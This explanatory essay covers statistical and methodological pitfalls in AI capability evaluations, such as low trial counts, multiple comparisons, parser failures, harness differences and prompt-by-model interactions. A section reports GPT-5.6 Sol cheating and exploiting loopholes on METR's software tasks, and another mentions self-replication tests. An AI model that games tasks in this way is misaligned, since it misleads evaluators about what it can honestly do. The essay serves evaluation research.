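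Each of the 21 could have a success rate of up to 25.9%. A test's *statistical power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. This test credits a system with the capability if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so for a system with success rate *p*, the power is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That is 89% when *p* is 20%, 65% when *p* is 10% and only 10% when *p* is 1%. The test's power therefore depends on both the system's success rate and the number of attempts it gets.

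The paper reports that self-replication "emerges" once the underlying model's average score on other capabilities passes 39, meaning that some systems above that score succeeded at least once in ten trials. But a success rate that rose smoothly from 1% to 20% would look much the same, because ten trials would usually include no successes at 1% and at least one at 20%.

The split into 11 and 21 doesn't by itself show that the systems differ. If all 32 had the same 4% success rate, about 11 of them would still have succeeded at least once. We know that their rates did differ because two systems, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded seven times out of ten. A table that records only "present" or "absent" leaves out this evidence.

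Comparing two systems directly leads to the same conclusion. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would divide the successes at least this unevenly if both systems had the same success rate. That probability is 0.3% for seven successes against none and 8.7% for four against none, so a system needs at least five successes in ten for its difference from a system with none to be significant at the 5% level. By this test, one success against none is no evidence of a difference. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison, but for one success against none, their method still gives a 24% chance that the system with no successes is the better of the two.

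Ten attempts per system are too few to detect even a large difference reliably. If the reference system succeeds half the time and the target always fails, Fisher's test will give a significant result only 62% of the time. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 40%, with the usual power of 80%, takes nearly 100 attempts per system.

### "Significant" for one model and not for another

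Evaluators often compare two models without testing the difference between them. They check whether each model does significantly better than chance, find that one does and the other doesn't, and conclude that only the first has the capability.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern gave the standard example of this mistake in 2006, and Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* sets it out briefly. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error. The first is significant (*p* = 0.012) and the second isn't (*p* = 0.32). The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of

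$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1,$$

so it is barely larger than its own standard error, and *p* is 0.29. The two experiments give no good reason to think that the effects differ.

In *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, Born (2019) describes showing neuroscience students these numbers as the results of two drugs and asking whether the first drug is significantly better than the second. The vast majority vote yes. He also teaches them to look at the "counternull", the value as far above the estimate as zero is below it. For the second drug the counternull is 20, so the data support an effect of 20 exactly as well as they support no effect.

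The mistake is just as easy to make with language models. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with four options, so guessing would get 25 right on average. One gets 36 right, which is significantly better than guessing (*p* is about 0.01), and the other gets 30, which isn't (*p* is about 0.25). But the six-point difference between them has a standard error of 6.6 points, so the models could easily be equally good. If two equally good models each have an 80% chance of a significant result, only one of them will get one 32% of the time.

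The remedy is to test the difference itself. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state, recorded six safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and one in 72 under another. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7, and Fisher's test gave *p* = 0.116. The paper calls this "a sparse observed imbalance, not an attributable effect" and doesn't claim that the first set of instructions made the model less safe.

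If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator should also compare them question by question. Bowyer and colleagues explain that hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out and the comparison becomes more precise. An evaluator who takes the reference model's score from an earlier paper usually can't do this, because they have only the total.

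### One model against eight

A claim that only the target model lacks a capability is usually based on comparing it with several models at once. Suppose that eight reference models have a mean score of 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the target scores 40, two standard deviations below the mean. A *z*-test, which treats that mean and standard deviation as exact, gives *p* = 0.023.

They aren't exact, because the evaluator estimated both from eight models. Small samples also underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, which makes the target look more unusual than it is. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient with a brain injury to a few healthy people. In 1998, Crawford and Howell popularised a solution in that field, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, set out as

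$$t_{n-1} = \frac{y^* - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{(n+1)/n}}.$$

Here *y*\* is the single case's score, and *ȳ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* controls. The square root allows for error in the mean. The *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal distribution, which allows for error in the standard deviation. For the target,

$$t_7 = \frac{40 - 60}{10\sqrt{9/8}} = -1.89,$$

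and the one-sided *p* is about 0.05, more than twice the naive figure.

This *p*-value also estimates the proportion of the reference population that would score lower than the target model. The *z*-test implies that only one comparable model in 44 would do so, but the corrected estimate is one in 20. Even the corrected estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval, calculated using a method described by Rittmo and McIntosh, that runs from less than 0.1% to about 23%. Eight models are too few to tell whether a score as low as 40 is very rare or fairly common.

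An evaluator can make the result look much stronger by testing whether the reference models' *mean* differs from 40. The standard error of that mean is only 3.5, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0004. But a mean above 40 doesn't show that individual models rarely score that low. Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five *t*-based methods for comparing a case with controls. Three were the same method in different forms, and it gave false alarms even more often than the *z*-test.

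Crawford and Howell's test assumes that scores are normally distributed. *Testing for a deficit in single case studies* (2006) found by simulation that skewed scores with heavy tails could raise the test's false alarm rate from 5% to 9.96% in small samples, and the *z*-test's to 14.31%. Benchmark scores may well be skewed when most models are near 100% and a few lag behind. If we assume nothing about the distribution, we can say only that a particular model among nine equal ones will come last by chance 11% of the time. Bringing that down to 5% would take 19 reference models.

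The test also has little power. If the target's true level were two standard deviations below the mean, the test would detect this only about half the time with eight reference models. An unlimited number of reference models would raise this only to about 64%, because the target still contributes a single score. *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) showed by simulation that retesting the single case increases power. Evaluators can rerun a model far more easily than a neuropsychologist can recall a patient. But rerunning the target reduces only the noise in its own score, not a study effect or the natural spread among models.

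### Repeated runs on the same items

Repeated runs on the same problem aren't independent, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. Ten runs on each of ten problems make 100 attempts, but 100 failures would rule out a success rate above 3% only if the attempts were independent.

Survey statisticians measure this dependence with the *intraclass correlation*, *ρ*, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If there are *m* results in each group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the *design effect*,

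$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

If *ρ* is 0, the attempts are independent and the factor is 1. If *ρ* is 1, ten runs on a problem give no more information than one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary error bars were about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates a nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

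Most of the variation was between templates (*ρ* ≈ 0.74). With ten variants of each template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. If runs on the same problem were this correlated, 100 failures would rule out only success rates above about 20%. This figure is rough because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound for zero successes assumes independent attempts.

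The dependence can be much weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Qiu estimated *ρ* between tasks from the same code repository at about 0.037. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

An evaluator who sees only failures can't estimate *ρ* from them, because the results don't vary. Qiu proposes taking it from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. On the GSM-Symbolic sets with few templates, widening the error bars in this way restored their coverage to between 93% and 98%. Qiu warns that *ρ* belongs to a particular model and benchmark, so a value from a reference model may not suit the target. The correction also worked poorly when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded; coverage fell as low as 76%.

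Adding new problems is usually better than repeating old ones. With *ρ* at 0.74, Qiu calculates that going from five to ten variants of each template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* could have counted 54 combinations of component and test regime instead of its 20 components, which would have lowered its bound from 13.9% to 5.4%. It gives the 5.4% figure only as a description and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

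Repeats help an evaluator find out how a model behaves on a particular item. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B each prompt 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures. A single response disagreed with the majority on about 7.5% of prompts, and taking three responses reduced this to 5%. The majority summarizes a propensity reasonably well, but an evaluator looking for a capability should also care about a single success in 20 runs.

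The ten self-replication trials all repeated a single task, so the 25.9% bound applies only to that task under those conditions. It doesn't cover how the same systems would do on a different task or with better tools.

### Searching many models and capabilities

So far the evaluator has had one model and one capability in mind. Someone who looks through a large table for anything unusual will almost certainly find it. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, reports scores for 14 models on nine kinds of risk, which makes 126 cells. Suppose that a table of this size covered nine capabilities, that all 14 models had every one of them, and that each test had a sensitivity of 95%. The expected number of false absences would be

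$$126 \times 0.05 = 6.3.$$

Some of these would fall in the same column, so two or more models would seem to lack that capability. But the chance that exactly one of the 14 models fails in a given column is 14 × 0.05 × 0.95¹³, or 36%. On average, about three of the nine capabilities would seem to be missing from only one model, even though every model had all nine.

Rankings can mislead in the same way. DeepSight found that eight models had the best score on at least one risk and that none was best on more than two. It concluded that a model's safety on one benchmark doesn't carry over to others. That may be true, but the distribution of first places isn't good evidence for it. If the nine first places had gone to models at random, we would expect about seven different winners, and there would be a 71% chance that no model won more than twice. The models' actual scores might be good evidence.

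The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, divides it by the full number for the smallest *p*-value, by one fewer for the next, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. *PresenceBench* used Holm's method on its safety comparisons, which raised the *p*-value of 0.116 to 0.579.

These corrections increase the number of trials needed to claim an absence. To rule out a 10% success rate in every one of 126 cells, with a 5% risk of even one mistake, an evaluator would need 75 straight failures in each cell instead of 29. Treating the first table as a search and retesting only the suspicious cells takes fewer trials. If there are six suspicious cells, each needs 46 straight failures in new trials. The original failures can't count towards the 46, because the evaluator chose those cells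 for having failed.

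## How much can the testing method change the result?

More trials reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help when the test can't detect a success. In a 2026 study, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B attempted about 14,000 questions in many languages and got fewer than 2% right. That is too many attempts for chance to explain the score, yet adding two worked examples to the prompt raised it to 44%.

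### An answer in the wrong format

In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, takes the same steps when the task is in another language. They ran eight models on six benchmarks in 41 languages, for about 2.4 million runs. Each model had to write a line beginning "Thought:", then a line beginning "Action:" with a tool's name and its arguments in brackets, and repeat the pair until it wrote an action called Finish. The tools were only names and never ran. A single regular expression, a pattern for searching text, extracted the actions from each reply.

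GPT-OSS seldom used this format. For example, it would write "We will use Translate." where the pattern required "Action:" and a tool with arguments. The pattern matched no action in 76.4% of its runs. On the four benchmarks with known correct answers, only 2.1% of runs gave an answer that the software could score. Even a model that read every language perfectly would have scored at most 2.1% under the same conditions. The test's sensitivity was therefore at most 2.1%, so a failed run would lower the odds that the model could do the task by only about 2%.

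Mukherjee and colleagues then added two or four worked examples to the prompt and changed nothing else. They did the same for Qwen3-235B, whose answers had already followed the format on these tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS: no examples | Two | Four | Qwen3: no examples | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 0.023 | 0.399 | 0.362 | 0.782 | 0.885 | 0.892 |
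| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 0.026 | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.855 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.017 | 0.513 | 0.570 | 0.611 | 0.756 | 0.750 |

Two examples raised the share of GPT-OSS's runs with a scorable answer from 2.1% to 58.4% across the four benchmarks. Accuracy on the scorable answers fell slightly, from 81% to 76%, so nearly all of the gain came from answers that the software could now read, not from the model getting better at the questions. The 81% comes from only 299 runs, whose questions were probably easier than most. Two examples also helped almost as much as four, as we would expect if the model was learning a format rather than a skill.

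On Belebele, the gap between GPT-OSS and Qwen3 shrank from 76 points to 49. Part of the remaining gap was still due to format, because more than 40% of GPT-OSS's runs with two examples had no scorable answer. If it had answered those questions as accurately as the others, its overall score would have been about 76% instead of 44%, and most of the gap might have closed. That estimate is optimistic, because accuracy on scorable answers fell as more answers became scorable, which suggests that the remaining questions were harder. The data show that GPT-OSS did worse than Qwen3 in this set-up, but we can't use them to measure how much worse it reads.

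Mukherjee and colleagues blame the parser, the software that reads the replies, and say that GPT-OSS wasn't broken. This seems right about its reading comprehension but a little generous to the model. They estimate that a more forgiving parser could have found a tool's name in 75% of the failed runs, but a tool's name doesn't answer a reading question. The model's median reply on Belebele was 33 characters long, so it often named a tool and stopped. Another 16.6% of the failed runs contained nothing. A better parser would have repaired much of the record of the model's steps, but fixing the test scores would also have required the model to behave differently.

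The same fault inflated GPT-OSS's scores for consistency across languages. The software compared the model's steps in different languages and treated two empty records as identical. This gave GPT-OSS the two highest raw consistency scores in the study, on two of the benchmarks where it had most often failed to produce a readable step. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the share of unreadable runs beside every score and not rank a model when that share exceeds about 20%. Aya-Expanse-8B, which its developer trained specifically for many languages, also exceeded this limit, with 31.2% of its runs unreadable. A reader who saw its score without that figure could easily conclude that the model is bad at multilingual work.

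### Four models at two temperatures

Even when the software can read the answers, a sampling setting can change which model looks exceptional. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded GPT-OSS and ranked four other models by how much a change of language altered their steps, not by accuracy. They ran every task twice in each language, measured how well the two runs in the same language agreed, and subtracted the agreement between runs in different languages. They also matched the runs for length, since short records tend to agree more. They did this at a temperature of 0.5 and repeated it at zero, where output is least random.

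| Model | Gap at temperature 0.5 | Gap at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.110 | 0.152 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.092 | 0.243 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.035 | 0.222 |

The model with the largest gap at 0.5 had the smallest at zero, and the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.80. With four models, two unrelated rankings would disagree at least this much one time in six, so the correlation is weak evidence on its own. The change in Sarvam-M is stronger evidence. Before matching for length, its gap on XNLI rose from 0.05 to 0.30, and the 95% intervals were far apart.

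Randomness had hidden the gap between Sarvam-M's agreement within a language and its agreement across languages. At temperature 0.5, its two runs in the same language agreed so poorly (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) that changing the language could hardly lower agreement further. At temperature zero, agreement within a language rose to 0.86, while agreement across languages stayed close to 0.6. Qwen3 remained inconsistent at both temperatures. Mukherjee and colleagues also divided each model's agreement across languages by its agreement within a language, and at temperature zero the result was between 71% and 73% for all four models. An evaluator who had tested only at 0.5 might have reported that Sarvam-M behaves the same way in every language and that the other three models lack this consistency.

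### One benchmark, two harnesses

Larger differences appear when the harness controls what a model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published two results on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

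The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for long tasks, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations by summarising the older parts.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the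 old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. These are the developer's figures for its own model, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with them.

Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't necessarily have revealed the cause. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the reasoning of two earlier models. Such a comparison can show where a model goes wrong, but not whether it would have gone wrong with its memory intact, since every run used the same kind of harness.

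The best Astra score to compare with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is 54.8%, which Astra got at "high" reasoning effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a July score of 30.16% for Opus 5, also at high effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to run. The page doesn't name the harness, but it was almost certainly the one now called Standard, because ARC Prize didn't announce until September that it would report two. Astra's 99.9% came from the other harness, so it isn't comparable, and its 62.7% is a weaker match because Astra reached it at "max" effort.

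Even these two scores aren't perfectly comparable. "High" is each developer's own label, and it may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both. The official harness may also have treated the developers unequally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings open to every customer are acceptable if testers report them and their cost, though they create "a potential parity issue". The Decoder took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which is more than he said. If there was such a disadvantage and it still affected Astra in September, the 25-point gap would understate Astra's lead in this kind of test.

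That article's headline has a different flaw, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.16% on a set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, so the public games seem easier, at least for Sol.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a worse comparison that news outlets widely made in September. They set Astra's 99.9% from one harness beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Astra was still far ahead, but a reader of the first pair of scores would think that Astra had mastered something Sol could barely attempt.

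Similarly, Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.16% don't show that only Astra can learn these games. NVIDIA reports that its agent system AVO raised Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with a search tool, file operations and the ability to write and run scripts. Both figures come from the makers of the systems, and both systems gave Opus 5 tools that Astra didn't have in the Provider Adapter. The results don't show that the two models are equal, but they make it very hard to argue that Opus 5 can't do the task at all.

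Earlier scores on the same leaderboard also need to be interpreted carefully. When ARC Prize announced Opus 4.8's score of 1.5% in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it said it had rewritten the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. Models tested before that change had less encouragement to use the only memory the harness allowed.

### What to do with a model that cheats

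The ARC-AGI-3 figures differ because the model had different help. For GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the runs stayed the same and only the grading changed. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, gave Sol its usual suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day each. METR calculates a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time.

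Sol often broke the rules or exploited a loophole instead of doing the task as METR intended. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model that it had tested in the same harness. It therefore calculated the result in three ways, which R&D World reports:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
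| Not at all | 71 hours (95% interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer notes that under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under either of the other two rules, it would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement, and the highest is well outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared, but the post doesn't read like advertising, since METR calls the new model the worst cheater so far.

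Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model finishes the work honestly when left to itself, which is closer to a propensity than a capability. Suppose two models could each solve eight out of ten day-long tasks honestly, but one cheats on four of those eight. The model that cheats scores 40% and the other scores 80%, so only the other appears able to do a day's work at least half the time. The result wrongly suggests that the model that cheats lacks this capability, even though the evaluator applied the same rule to both.

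Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault, because a model that finds the answer key gets credit for work it may be unable to do. Discarding the attempts is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes its failures and inflates the result. Discarding attempts also left METR without data for several of its longest tasks, which helps explain the enormous interval. Recalculating from the same runs can't settle the matter, so someone would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

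### Five sources of difference

These cases involve five parts of a test that an evaluator can change without changing the model. The table gives one measured effect for each.

| Part of the test | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and examples | Two worked examples for Qwen3 on Belebele | 0.782 to 0.885 |
| Tools and context management | Standard harness to Provider Adapter, for Astra at high effort | 54.8% to 99.9% |
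| Reasoning and token budget | Low to max effort, for Astra in the Standard harness | 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Answer extraction | A more forgiving parser for GPT-OSS (estimated) | Runs with readable steps from 23.6% to 81.3% |
| Grading | Cheating as failure or as success, for GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they don't show which part matters most in general. An evaluator also can't add them up, because one setting can change the effect of another. Changing the reasoning effort moved Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, from 96.7% with no reasoning to 99.9% at high effort. A model that has lost its earlier plans needs to think hard on every turn, while one that still has them may not. More effort doesn't always help. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning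 set to "none" and 17.5% at "low". ARC Prize gives a single score for each setting, so part of the drop may be noise, but an evaluator who had tried only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning hurts.

Budgets can also cause less visible failures. Running Opus 4.8 on the 55 semi-private games cost more than $10,000, so ARC Prize announced a fixed limit on the cost of each game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that when a model doesn't produce all its outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. A model that reaches the spending limit can therefore get the same mark as one that couldn't solve the tasks.

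### How much of prompt sensitivity is rigid scoring?

Prompt effects and extraction effects are easy to confuse, because a new prompt can change the form of an answer as well as its content. Many studies have reported that small changes of wording greatly change scores and even reverse rankings. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from the scoring. They had GPT-4o write 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks and tested seven models, such as Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, which are now old. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules and then with a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

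The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Under the automatic rules, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper reports a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 prompts and is presumably a typo for 0.017.) Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

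Under the automatic rules, an evaluator with an unlucky prompt could have found that Gemma-2 scored no better than guessing, since most of the questions have four options. If published studies of other models had used luckier prompts, Gemma-2 would have seemed to be the only model that couldn't answer school science questions. With the judge, none of the 12 prompts would have given that impression.

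Automatic scoring can produce rankings as stable as those from the judge. For mathematics questions, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 under both this rule and the judge. For the multiple-choice tests, however, the rule compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of reading an answer. Switching to the judge therefore changed both how the models answered and how strictly the software marked them, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

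The case is also weaker on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua and colleagues' main figure for that test is 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models, and rankings look steadier when the models' scores are further apart.

People also marked 600 answers for each benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 prompts, and they largely agreed with the judge. This matters because a lenient judge could have produced stable scores by accepting wrong answers. But in the same data, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every prompt, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond. These changes mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark, but they may not when the claim that a model lacks a capability depends on a handful of questions about one narrow skill.

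Hua and colleagues varied the wording, the layout of the options and how they asked for a reply. They didn't add worked examples or tell a model anything new about what the tester wanted, so their result doesn't cover the added sentence that raised Claude 2.1's score. It can't explain the ARC-AGI-3 results either, because software scores those games from the model's moves without having to interpret an answer.

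The prompt still affects the results of more recent models. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 papers submitted to a language-technology venue. They used five prompts, from a bare request for a review to one that included the venue's guidelines and gave the model the role of a senior expert. The correlation between GPT-5.4's overall scores and the closest human score for each paper averaged 0.246 across the prompts and was 0.381 with the best one. Because the comparison uses scores, the wording of the reviews can't account for the difference.

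Hatzel and colleagues picked the best prompt after seeing the results, which exaggerates its advantage, and they ran GPT-5.4 only once per prompt. Still, every model did better with its best prompt, and the ranking of the six models hardly changed. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the older Gemma-3-27B both on average (0.246 against 0.240) and with each model's best prompt (0.381 against 0.306). But a reviewer who took GPT-5.4's average from one study and Gemma's best score from another would wrongly rank Gemma higher.

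## Is it enough to give every model the same prompt?

Models don't always respond to prompts as similarly as Hatzel and colleagues' six reviewers did. A prompt that helps one model can hurt another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In research on whether language models can detect a change to their own internal states, a Llama model appeared to be the only one of three with the ability under one shared prompt, and the only one without it under another.

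### Putting a thought into Claude

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. These encode information about the text so far. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect when he altered their activations. To get a pattern that stands for bread, for example, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Adding this *concept vector* to the activations in an unrelated conversation makes the model more likely to mention bread.

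In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, he added a concept vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The claim to detect a thought is more interesting than the naming, because an injected "bread" pattern easily explains why a model would say "bread", but not why it would say that someone had tampered with its thoughts.

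Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 3%. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the models didn't say "yes" any more often.

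All nine released models got the same prompt, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The others' low scores don't necessarily mean that they have little of the ability. Some older models were reluctant to take part in the exercise, and variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, so the older models' low scores were partly due to a propensity, like Claude 2.1's misses on the needle test. Wording also mattered for Opus 4.1. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

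### Twenty-four prompts and three models

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues varied the prompt systematically. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a fairly small model with open weights. They injected a concept only while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply, and stopped before asking about it. A model stores its intermediate results for earlier text and reuses them, so the injection could affect the answer only through those stored results. The visible conversation was the same with and without an injection. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes", which can reveal shifts too small to see in sampled answers.

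They described the intervention in four ways: correctly, as altering the activations; wrongly, as fine-tuning the model; vaguely, by asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient"; and poetically, by asking whether anything was echoing. They combined each description with each of five documents and with no document, which made 24 prompts. One document, meant to help, told the model that it could introspect, explained how its stored results might carry the information, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The other four were poetic prose about attention, meaningless Latin filler, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

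With the correct description and no document, Qwen-32B said "yes" with probability 0.2% when nothing had been injected and 0.3% when something had. An evaluator who sampled answers would need about 39,000 trials of each kind to detect this difference with 80% power. With the helpful document, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. None of the other documents helped nearly as much with this description, so the extra length, the cheerful tone and the topic of introspection don't explain the gain. But the helpful document both explained a mechanism and assured the model that the ability exists, and no condition tested them separately.

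Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarised each condition by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of injections the model detects and the share of control trials on which it correctly says "no". Guessing gives 50%. With the correct description, Qwen-32B scored between 42% and 70%, depending on the document. The score fell below 50% with the poetry-like document because injections then made the model less likely to say "yes". The highest score across the 24 prompts was 84%, from the vague question with the Latin filler, even though that prompt contained little useful information.

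The prompt also changed which concepts the model could identify. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They recovered "death" from one of its last layers 89% of the time with the poetic wording and the history of psychology, but 6% of the time with the correct description and the helpful document.

They then repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy with the correct description of the intervention.

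| Model | No document | Helpful document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Even if an evaluator gives all three models the same prompt, the conclusion depends on which prompt it is. With the prompt that has no document, the evaluator would conclude that Llama can detect injections and that the Qwen models can barely do so, if at all. With the helpful document, the evaluator would conclude that only Llama lacks the ability.

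Injections still affected Llama's answers with the document, but they made it less likely to say "yes", which is the wrong direction. Its false positive rate was 97%, so its balanced accuracy of 37.9% means that it said "yes" on only about 73% of the trials with an injection.

The full prompts suggest one reason for the false positives, though nobody has tested it. The correct description first says that half of the trials are controls, but then states, "A concept has been injected into this message and the next, prefilled message." This sentence also appears in the control trials, where it is false. A model that treated it as true would answer "yes" every time. Llama's score without the document means that it answered "yes" on at most half of the control trials, but the document may have made the statement more believable.

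The results for the larger models come from three random seeds, compared with ten for Qwen-32B, and from the same nine hand-picked concepts. The seeds alone are unlikely to explain a change of 37 points, but the change could be smaller or larger with other concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the prompt identical but used different injection strengths, from 2.5 for Llama to 20 for Qwen-32B, and the same strength doesn't necessarily have the same effect in different models.

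### Why the same wording isn't the same test

A study effect that raised every model's score by 20 points would leave the differences between them unchanged, so giving every model the same prompt would remove it from the comparison. Llama's reversal is a *model-by-method interaction*, in which a change of method helps one model and does nothing for another, or harms it. If *S* is a model's score, the size of the interaction between models A and B and methods 1 and 2 is

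$$(S_{A,2} - S_{A,1}) - (S_{B,2} - S_{B,1}).$$

This would be zero if the document had the same effect on both models. For Qwen-32B and Llama it is

$$(69.6 - 50.1) - (37.9 - 75.2) = 56.8$$

points. Averaged over the two prompts, the models are only about three points apart, but Llama leads by 25 points with one prompt and Qwen leads by 32 with the other. More trials with either prompt would only make an evaluator more confident in that prompt's ranking.

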